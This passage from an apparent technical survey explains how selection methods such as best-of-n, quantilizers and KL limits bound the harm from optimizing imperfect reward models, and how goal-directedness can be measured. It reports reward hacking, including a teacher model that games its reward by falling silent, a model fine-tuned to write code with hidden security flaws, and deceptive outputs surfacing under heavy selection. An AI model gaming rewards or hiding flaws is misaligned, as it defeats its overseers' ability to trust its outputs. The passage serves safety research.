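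Pessimism prevented the losses with OASST, but it reduced Mistral's gain with ARMO. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers picked its best β but kept best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed similarly. They had expected this, since answers in these tests are either right or wrong. They suggest the difference might be larger if graders also checked the reasoning.

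### Is best-of-n optimal after all?

A year later, Sriraman and Block proved that tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when judged by win rate instead of average true reward. They measured the scorer's error as the share of random pairs of base answers that the scorer and the true reward rank in opposite orders, with ties counting as half an error. Doubling all the scores changes their squared error but doesn't change this pairwise error or the answer best-of-n returns.

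The proof combines two limits. The first is on how much the scorer's errors can distort the win rate. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the distortion is at most about n times the pairwise error. The scorer that overrates one answer in 1,000 misjudges about 0.2% of pairs, so with 16 candidates the distortion is at most about three percentage points. The second limit is the chance that n samples contain nothing as good as the comparison policy's answers. Sriraman and Block show that no other method can improve much on the best balance between the two.

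Both results hold because a rare answer can greatly affect average reward but hardly affects the win rate. Suppose that 99.9% of a model's answers have a true reward between 0 and 0.01, and the rest have a reward of 1. One system always returns an answer worth 1, and a second always returns the best of the ordinary answers. The second system's average reward is 0.99 lower, but it still beats 99.9% of base answers, so its win rate is only 0.05 percentage points lower. Huang and colleagues' proof relies on cases in which the scorer misjudges a small set of answers that strongly affect the average.

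Which result matters more depends on how the system is used. Win rate suits chatbots whose answers people only compare in pairs, but a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one each count as one loss. If a system gives fatal advice about a drug in 1% of its answers, that advice lowers its win rate by at most one percentage point.

A good win rate still depends on choosing n well. Sriraman and Block therefore propose drawing N candidates, ranking them, and returning one at random from the top N/M. With N = 3,100 and M = 31, for example, the system picks at random from the top 100. No answer can become much more than M times as likely, so drawing more candidates doesn't increase exposure to the scorer's errors. With the scorer that overrates one answer in 1,000, M = 31 gives an average quality of about 0.95 for any large N, slightly above the peak of best-of-n. The developer still has to choose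 M. Sriraman and Block also show that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate, so which remedy is better depends on the criterion.

### Finding the peak

A developer who can obtain true rewards for a sample of answers can look for the best n directly. Khalaf and colleagues convert proxy scores to ranks and calculate how the average true reward changes with n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the point where this change is zero. For soft best-of-n, the average true reward peaks at the setting where a higher proxy rank no longer goes with a higher true reward among the answers the system would return.

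They support the method with a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection increases. They state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose that answers are worthless if the scorer ranks them between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and that all other answers have a reward of 1. The average reward under best-of-n is 0.91 with one candidate, 0.30 with 20, 0.90 with 1,000, and almost zero with 100,000. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-n when the true reward changes direction at most once as the scorer's ranking rises. Otherwise, a developer who stops at the first fall may miss a later rise, and a rise may not last.

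In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt from a summarization dataset. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates.

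A more realistic test followed Gao and colleagues by treating one reward model as the true reward and training smaller proxy models to imitate it. The proxies had 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels corrupted in some runs. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses per prompt for 800 prompts. Tuning recovered the peak when the true reward rose and then fell, but when the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, the best choice was not to select at all.

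### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Choosing a smaller n gives up good candidates along with misleading ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network tends to predict poorly on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. Game-playing systems have long used prediction error in the opposite way, as a "curiosity" reward for exploring unfamiliar situations.

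The researchers trained the predictor on GSM8K answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used OASST as the scorer. They tested up to 512 candidates on GSM8K and on two harder problem sets. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Scorer alone | Scorer with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
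| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, which includes many problems outside mathematics, selecting by the scorer gave very poor results. On both harder tests, picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the scorer worked best, so the penalty there was replacing the scorer more than correcting it.

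The reward model ranked a long, step-by-step but wrong answer first out of 1,000 on a question about how much more laundry one person does than another. The answer gave 50 pounds, and the correct difference is 100. The penalty for unfamiliar answers moved it to 996th place. On another question, the penalty raised a short correct answer from 976th place to first. The long answer had also ignored the required format, which probably helped make it look unfamiliar, so the method may owe some of its success to the strict formats of these tests. It would also penalize an answer that was unusual only because it was better than the rest.

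The versions of the predictor that reproduced the reward model's features most closely gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they could also predict the features of unusual answers.

### Adjusting to each question

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) varies the strength of selection for each question according to how the proxy scores are distributed near the top of their range. If high scores are rare, it uses weights close to exponential tilting, which strongly favour the few best candidates. If many answers score near the maximum, it uses weights close to the linear ones in InferenceTimePessimism.

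The Hill estimate distinguishes these cases by how far the top scores fall short of the maximum. It is calculated by dividing the shortfall of the score ranked K+1 by each of the top K shortfalls, then averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. Suppose the maximum is 1, K is 4, and the top five scores for one question are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.84 and 0.68. The shortfalls double each time, and the estimate is 1.73. For a second question with scores of 0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.26, the shortfalls are nearly equal, and the estimate is only 0.03. With a typical setting, the first question gets weights 95% of the way towards the cautious rule, and the second about 26%.

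Hsu and colleagues tested the adaptive method with three base models and four reward models, using up to 1,024 candidates, on questions like those Huang and colleagues used. They also tested it on general instructions, using a separate reward model to measure the true reward. Best-of-n and exponential weights often raised the true reward at first and then lowered it, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally reached a higher true reward than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the later decline. Its estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and can be inaccurate when the scores form several clusters.

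A more basic limitation is that the method uses only the scores, not their errors. In the example where one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score, the scores are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and they would look nearly the same if the scorer made no mistakes. The Hill estimate can't distinguish the two cases, although a large n is safe only when the scorer makes no mistakes.

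### More compute without more pressure

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) fixes the target distribution in advance and spends extra compute on approximating it. Faria and Smith point out that best-of-n behaves roughly like exponential tilting with a strength λ that rises with n, so every increase in n changes the target distribution. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a λ of about 1.6 at n = 16 and 3.1 at n = 1,000.

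Their method, QAlign, keeps λ constant. Like the method in *Reasoning with Sampling*, it repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point, but decides which versions to keep by their scores and lengths. If the new version scores higher and isn't longer than the old one, QAlign accepts it. A lower-scoring version can replace the old one with a probability that depends on the difference in score. With λ = 2, for example, QAlign accepts a version of the same length that scores 0.5 lower 37% of the time. After many rounds, it returns the most common final answer or, for open-ended questions, the text most similar to the others.

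With a reward model trained for the task, QAlign raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 35% on GSM8K, relative to a single answer. The gain was 98% on GSM-Symbolic, a variant with altered problem details. With a general reward model and a different base model, the average gain over five tests was 57%. QAlign outperformed best-of-n in both settings, and its accuracy did not fall with more compute. But if λ is too high, the target favours answers that the scorer overrates, and more compute brings the system closer to that target.

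## Does a limit on selection or divergence also limit harm?

To choose n or λ well, a developer has to know something about the scorer's errors. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called the quantilizer, which aims to limit harm even when the errors are unknown and fall in the worst possible places.

A quantilizer ranks outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution (the top 10% if q = 0.1). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. The score then favours effective actions, and the base distribution keeps the system away from actions that people would hardly ever take.

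The quantilizer divides the base probability of each output in the top fraction by q and gives every output below the cut-off a probability of zero. An output that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is at most its base probability divided by q. So no output is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy.

This also limits expected harm. Suppose that each output x has a cost c(x), zero or positive, that the score leaves out. Then

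expected cost = Σ new(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ base(x) · c(x).

If one in 100,000 of a chatbot's ordinary answers about a drug does serious harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does serious harm at most once in 10,000 answers. With q = 0.01, the limit is once in 1,000. These limits hold even if the scorer ranks every harmful answer at the top, and the developer doesn't need to know which answers are harmful.

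Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher average score under the same limit on worst-case expected cost. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem. If a method makes some output L times as likely as the base policy does, and all the cost lies on that output, the expected cost is L times that of the base policy. The largest likelihood ratio is therefore the factor by which expected cost can grow in the worst case. If that ratio is capped at 1/q, a method gets the highest average score by multiplying the probabilities of outputs by 1/q, starting with the highest-scoring, until the new probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer does this.

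### The limit for best-of-n

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It can return an output x only if at least one of its n draws is x. Each draw is x with probability base(x), so the probability that at least one draw is x is at most n × base(x). Best-of-n therefore makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy, so its expected harm is at most n times the base policy's.

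The proof doesn't depend on which scorer is used, so it holds with or without ties and repeated answers. It also covers soft best-of-n and any other rule that returns one of n independent draws.

Best-of-1,000 and a quantilizer with q = 0.001 can each make an output at most 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base policy. The quantilizer scores slightly higher, with an average rank of 0.9995 against 0.9990, but reliably finding the top thousandth takes many more draws. Sriraman and Block's method, which draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top N/M, is in effect a practical quantilizer with q = 1/M. On average, N × base(x) of the candidates are copies of x, and each has at most an M/N chance of being returned, so the method makes x at most M times as likely as the base policy does, however large N is.

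This version of the quantilizer is easy to build for a language model with a scorer, although LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Finding a base policy that is safe enough is harder.

The ceiling rises quickly when a system selects in stages. In the example where a chatbot picks the best of four candidates for each of ten blocks, each choice can make a block four times as likely, so a complete answer can become 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely.

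### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

Suppose a disastrous output has a probability of one in a billion under the base policy. Best-of-1,000 sampling can raise this to at most one in a million, and its divergence from the base policy is 5.9 nats. A different policy with the same divergence could produce that output almost a third of the time.

That policy returns the disastrous output with probability α and otherwise behaves exactly like the base policy. Writing p for the output's base probability, its divergence is approximately

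α · log(α/p) + (1 − α) · log(1 − α),

a simplified version of a formula in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024). With p at one in a billion, α = 0.315 gives 5.9 nats. The table shows the highest probability that each limit allows.

| Base probability of the output | Under best-of-1,000 | Under any policy within 5.9 nats |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 47.8% |
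| One in a billion | One in a million | 31.5% |
| One in a trillion | One in a billion | 23.4% |

Making the disaster a thousand times rarer under the base policy also makes it a thousand times rarer under best-of-n, but lowers the figure in the last column by only about a quarter to a third. This is because KL divergence averages the logarithms of the factors by which a policy changes each output's probability. The policy in the middle row makes the disaster 315 million times as likely, but the logarithm of that factor is only 19.6, and its weight in the average is less than a third. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every output it can return by the same factor, so the average and maximum of these logarithms are equal.

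A KL limit would have to be 5.9 millionths of a nat to keep the probability of the one-in-a-billion output below one in a million, and a limit that small would rule out almost any useful change.

Training would produce such a policy only if the disastrous output raised the average reward. It did in LawrenceC's example because one sentence had a mistaken reward of 100,000. If rewards always lie between 0 and 1, ideal training with a KL penalty of strength β makes no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy. With β = 0.145, that ceiling is about 1,000, the same as for best-of-1,000, but it rises steeply as β falls. A KL penalty can therefore imply a useful ceiling, but only if the reward is bounded, β is large enough and training gets close to the ideal policy. We can't confirm that training got close by measuring the final divergence.

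### What the guarantee assumes

A ceiling on the likelihood ratio limits the risk of harm only to a multiple of the base policy's risk. Best-of-1,000 can make an answer up to 1,000 times as likely, so if one in 1,000 of the base policy's answers is harmful, the limit still allows harm every time.

Showing that the base policy is safe enough can take a lot of testing. If N random answers are all harmless, a developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/N. After 10,000 harmless answers, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, and best-of-1,000 could raise that to 30%. For the same confidence that the rate after selection is below one in 1,000, the developer would need to check about three million answers from the base policy and find them all harmless.

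The simple guarantee also depends on the sign of the hidden part. Carey treats the true reward as the score plus a hidden part, and the guarantee assumes that the hidden part is never positive. Suppose it averages −1 under the base policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can then lower the average to −10 at worst. But if some outputs can be better than their score by up to 1 point, the worst case becomes −19. This happens when the hidden part is 1 for 90% of outputs and −19 for the top-scoring tenth. Under the base policy, the benefits offset nearly half of the harm, but the quantilizer selects only the harmful tenth.

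If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and Carey proves that only an exact copy of the base policy has one. If harms are limited but benefits aren't, the quantilizer has a guarantee, but copying the base policy or maximizing the score gives a better one.

Repeated use adds to the risk in two ways. First, rare events become likely over many answers. If best-of-1,000 raises a disaster's probability to one in a million per answer, a system that answers a million questions has a 63% chance of causing it at least once. Under the base policy, the chance would be 0.1%.

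The other arises when harm depends on a combination of actions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a dangerous plan has ten steps, and a person would take each step one time in ten. The person would complete the plan by chance once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately could complete it every time. The ceiling of 10 applies to the whole plan only if the quantilizer ranks and selects whole plans, but the quantilizer then has just 3.3 bits of selection for all ten steps together.

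Carey tested quantilizers in three simple environments with deliberately poor proxy rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its proxy reward was how far it leaned. In another, a car was rewarded for being far to the right rather than for finishing quickly. The third was a pinball game where players could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of human attempts.

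Reinforcement learning on the proxy earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward in all three environments, and the quantilizers beat it each time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better at hopping than a network that imitated all the human attempts, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network in the other two environments. Pinball was the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied. The small number of examples may have affected the results, since there were only 380 pinball games and the top tenth contained just 38.

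### Power and safety

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) argues that a quantilizer can't become more capable than its base policy without becoming less safe. He imagines building one from a language model trained on human writing, with a prompt asking what a good person would do to accomplish a task. A single sample is about as safe as a person and no more capable. It is very unlikely to describe a way to take over the world, but equally unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base policy.

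Taking the best of many samples makes it more likely that the model writes as a more brilliant biologist than any now living, and also that it writes what a deceptive AI would write while posing as a good biologist. The brilliant biologist would be useful, but their inventions could also be more dangerous. Jermyn adds that this is an inefficient use of compute, because q = 0.001 requires about 1,000 samples and provides only 10 bits of optimization. He suspects that a bigger model or longer training would be more competitive.

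One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer, on tasks that need only a little filtering, than systems that maximize a score without a trusted base distribution. They aren't meant to make generative models safer. The commenter expected the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter less than the danger that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with. If safety were solved, a developer could avoid the extra computation by training a second model on the filtered outputs.

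Another suggested adding a model's outputs to its training data, so that the work it predicts from a fairly good biologist gradually improves and the developer never has to request anything extraordinary. Jermyn granted that this might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI, but thought a gradual path from an average person to a dangerous model was quite possible. The ceilings from each round also multiply, as they do when a developer repeatedly distils best-of-2.

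How much the trade-off matters depends on the base probabilities of a solution, s, and a harmful output, h. To make the solution likely, a system must be allowed to multiply an output's probability by roughly 1/s, which could make the harmful output as likely as h/s. If one answer in 1,000 solves the problem and one in a billion is disastrous, best-of-1,000 finds a solution 63% of the time with at most a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, provided that the scorer recognizes solutions. But if the solution is as rare as the disaster, the limit no longer guarantees that disaster is unlikely. Jermyn's argument therefore applies mainly to tasks far beyond the base policy's ability, where people would also most want a more powerful system.

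A third commenter pointed out that the guarantee relies on hidden harm being limited, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. The guarantee only requires the average harm under the base policy to be finite, so the harm from a single output can be unlimited. But sampling can't measure that average if it depends mostly on events too rare to appear in the sample.

### Scores with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL limit does not cap the average score when scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed and have a finite average. Scores are heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases. For any target, however high, and any nonzero KL limit, however small, some policy within the limit has an average score above the target.

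The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of all outputs scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. It keeps relative probabilities the same among the outputs above t and among those at or below t. The outputs above t each score more than t and appear c/t of the time, so they add at least c to the average score. As t grows, their share of the outputs shrinks, and so does the divergence.

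For example, suppose every score is at least 1 and the chance that a score exceeds t is 1/t². The average score is then 2. The table shows the effect of the construction with c = 10.

| Threshold | Base chance of exceeding it | New chance | New average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 21.8 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 22.0 | 0.011 |
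| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22.0 | 0.00015 |

In the last row, the average score is 11 times what it was, even though the system behaves like the base policy 99,999 times out of 100,000. If the scores were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.00015 nats could raise the average by at most 0.017 standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues show that if the heavy tail comes from the scorer's errors and the true reward has light tails, the average true reward must approach that of the base policy as the divergence goes to zero. The proxy reward can rise without limit while the true reward hardly changes, a result they call "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little misleading, since the theorem shows only that the optimization achieves nothing. It doesn't show whether the optimization also does harm, which depends on what the rare, high-scoring outputs are.

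If the errors are independent of the true reward and have sufficiently heavy tails, selecting by an ever-higher threshold ends up no better than picking at random, as happened with best-of-n when a few errors were enormous. The ceiling on the likelihood ratio still limits how much harm the selected outputs can do, but it doesn't ensure that they are good.

Results are much better when the scorer's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if the true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But this guarantee can fail without independence. In one of their examples, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer makes errors only on answers whose true reward is between −1 and 1. Those errors have a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is then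 about a million times as likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error as from an excellent answer. However high the threshold, the average true reward of the selected answers never gets much above 1.

To check whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers scored 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with Starling, a reward model of the same size. The scores looked approximately normal. A smaller reward model gave a similar result on random strings of tokens, while Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A search for adversarial inputs found one with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

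So the theorem probably doesn't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the errors depend on the true reward. They also caution that they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and that future rewards may have heavier tails. For example, an agent might be rewarded for its profit from trading stocks, and financial returns are heavy-tailed.

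The theorem doesn't apply if a developer caps the reward, for instance at 1. But if the trading agent's reward is capped at both ends, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. *Beyond Expectations*, by Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), addresses rare failures by letting developers specify improvements at chosen quantiles, such as the worst 1% of outputs, instead of maximizing the average reward as ordinary training does. That should help with failures common enough to appear in samples, but a one-in-a-billion output would have almost no effect on the worst 1%.

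### When the base policy is a prediction

Developers use KL limits to keep a system close to behaviour they trust, usually that of people. But a language model's base policy is a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the difference between this model and a real person can make a KL limit unreliable.

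Part of the problem is that KL divergences don't combine the way distances do. Suppose people never take a certain action, and a model trained to imitate them takes it one time in 10,000. The divergence of the people's behaviour from the model is only 0.0001 nats, so the imitation is excellent. A new policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people's behaviour, because it sometimes does something they never do.

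The main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has observed and gives more weight to shorter ones. One explanation is that people will go on behaving as they always have. Another is that they will do so until an event that has never happened before, such as the start of a particular year, and then do whatever maximizes a given reward. Both fit the past equally well, but the second takes a slightly longer program because it must also describe the event, the reward and a way to search for the best actions.

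If the extra description takes 20 bits, the second explanation has at least about a millionth of the weight of the first. A policy that waits for the event and then maximizes the reward behaves just as that explanation predicts, so its divergence from the predictor is at most about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. This bound covers everything the policy does after the event, however long it runs and however carefully the people in the training data behaved.

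More training data barely helps, because there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A single best-of-1,000 choice among complete courses of action would be safer here. If the predictor gives the dangerous behaviour a probability of one in a million, selection can raise that to at most one in 1,000, whereas a divergence limit of 13.9 nats would let the system behave this way every time. However, the 1,000-fold limit applies to the predictor's probability of the behaviour, not to the probability that the people it imitates would behave that way, and making a separate choice at each step would multiply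 the limit.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The model continued a conversation between a teacher and a student, and they used reinforcement learning to change the teacher's part. The reward was another program's rating of how positive the student's replies were. They capped the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

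With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, because the original Mixtral also predicted more silence once the conversation had gone quiet. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of it to move partway towards the same pattern. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat version 89% of the time and to the 10-nat version 85% of the time.

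In longer conversations with the same total limit, the average divergence per token was lower, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

They doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations, the frequency that corresponds to 10 nats. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from people than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. The experiment matches the theorem only loosely, because silence is a simple behaviour but high-reward behaviour may not be simple in general. It also used only a few training runs and a crude reward, and the outcome was unhelpful rather than dangerous.

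Cohen and colleagues don't recommend replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some outputs to others. A 10% limit on that distance would let a policy give 10% probability to an action the base policy never takes. A finite KL divergence at least rules out such actions.

They propose changing the base policy instead. Their "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible explanation of people's behaviour assigns to it. Suppose there are two such explanations and three possible actions.

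| Action | First explanation | Second explanation | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 70%, and the remaining 30% of the time the imitator asks a person what to do. If the correct explanation is among those it considers, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. Any policy then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from people, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from people. The system therefore can't take an action that people would never take.

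The imitator asks for help less often as it learns, but it may never stop. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on such a group where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might overlook the same possibility. Keeping a system close to human behaviour could also limit how far it surpasses people.

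## Do the numbers track pursuit of a goal?

A ceiling on the likelihood ratio limits harm whether or not a system has a goal. But much of the worry about AI is about systems that do have one, because a system pursuing a bad goal keeps working towards it when circumstances change. Selection bits or KL divergence would indicate this only if systems with high numbers pursued the same aim in other situations and systems with low numbers did not, and there are simple counterexamples to both.

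### Selection without much of an aim, and an aim without selection

Suppose a program asks a language model for 1,000 poems and displays the shortest. It applies almost 10 bits of selection and diverges from the base policy by up to 5.9 nats. But the program only compares lengths. It doesn't reword the request to get shorter poems, and it does nothing when there are no poems to compare. Replacing the length counter with a scorer that predicts which poem will persuade readers to send money would make the program more worrying without changing its selection bits.

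In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case. They placed GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in grids of open squares and walls and told it to reach a goal square. At each step the model read a text map of the whole grid, reasoned, and gave one move. Nothing selected among alternative moves, so the selection bits and the divergence from the agent's own base policy were both zero.

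The agent still headed for the goal in a wide range of grids. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The weights already contained whatever optimization produced this behaviour.

The agent pursued the goal imperfectly. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It also made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls. They point out that such failures may come from a lack of ability rather than a lack of pursuit. They therefore trained probes, small networks that read information from a model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal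 were. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

The agent's divergence from an earlier version of the model would be higher, but training can change a model greatly without giving it a stable aim. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tested versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on narrow sets of examples. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI. One had learned to write code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original model took the same position every time. The new answers are presumably rare under the original model, so the divergence on this question would be large, but no single aim explains these answers.

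### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps us predict what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The calculation starts with a utility function that the system might be pursuing. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, it finds the policy that reaches that level while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond the goal and a level of competence. For a single decision, these policies have the form

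probability of an action ∝ e^(β × expected utility of the action).

With β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. A negative β describes a system that avoids the goal. MEG uses the β that best predicts the system's actual behaviour:

MEG = average of log [probability under the best-fitting policy / probability under random choice].

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or right, and moves one way. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting policy has β = 0.69 and also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50 under this policy and −0.69 under random choice, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

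The 80% mouse's score is also its KL divergence from random choice. In general, MEG is the part of that divergence that the goal explains:

MEG = KL(behaviour ‖ random choice) − KL(behaviour ‖ best-fitting policy).

The best-fitting policies are exponentially tilted versions of random choice, so the second term is the wasted divergence described in the comparison of reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Comparing four mice shows the effect of subtracting it.

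| Mouse | KL from random choice (nats) | MEG for cheese (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left behaves far from randomly, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict its moves. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance, good or bad, is an accident. Multiplying all the utilities by 10 or adding 100 to each doesn't change the score, since β adjusts to compensate.

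### When nobody knows the goal

If the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score across a set of utility functions. For a mouse whose utility can depend only on the cheese, there are effectively three functions: it wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care. In larger environments, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function as a neural network and adjust it to predict the behaviour as well as possible. The search may miss the best function, so the result is a lower bound on MEG.

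They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. As they made the agent's moves more random, both scores fell towards zero. They then kept the agent optimal and enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the known goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuit. The score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behaviour well.

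The results depend heavily on which variables the utility function can include. The mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 nats if utility can depend on where it ends up. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility can depend on the actions themselves, so there is little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A system may also score low because the analyst never measured what it pursues, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

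The program that displays the shortest of 1,000 poems has a MEG of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, with respect to length, assuming no ties. In bits, that equals its selection bits, because the program reliably makes the one best choice out of 1,000. A trivial aim doesn't lower the score, but MEG can still be used to identify the aim, since the same program scores zero for any quality of the poems unrelated to length.

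The grid agent has four moves at each step. On a 20-step route with only one best move at each step, perfect play scores 40 bits for reaching the goal and zero selection bits. Each further step in a new situation adds evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal, whereas the poem program needs a thousand candidates to produce its 10 bits in one choice.

### Comparing policies with and without a reward

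Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how likely a policy is to arise in two ways. One draws a policy completely at random. The other draws a reward function at random and then takes a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that reward. The goal-directedness of a policy is

G = probability of drawing it through a reward / probability of drawing it directly.

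In a simple example, there are two rooms, A and B, each with a random reward, and an agent can stay or move at each step. There are four fixed policies, each with a 1-in-4 chance of being drawn directly. If B has the higher reward, the best policy is to go to B and stay there, and if A does, it is to go to A and stay there. If we instead draw the rewards at random and take the best policy for them, each of these two policies has a 1-in-2 chance of being chosen, twice its chance of being drawn directly, so each has G = 2. The other two policies, always staying put and always switching rooms, are never optimal, so both have G = 0.

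Listing every reward function is impossible in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on examples of both kinds of policy. If the training set has equal numbers of each, G = p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that a policy came from a reward. The two good policies above would get p = 2/3.

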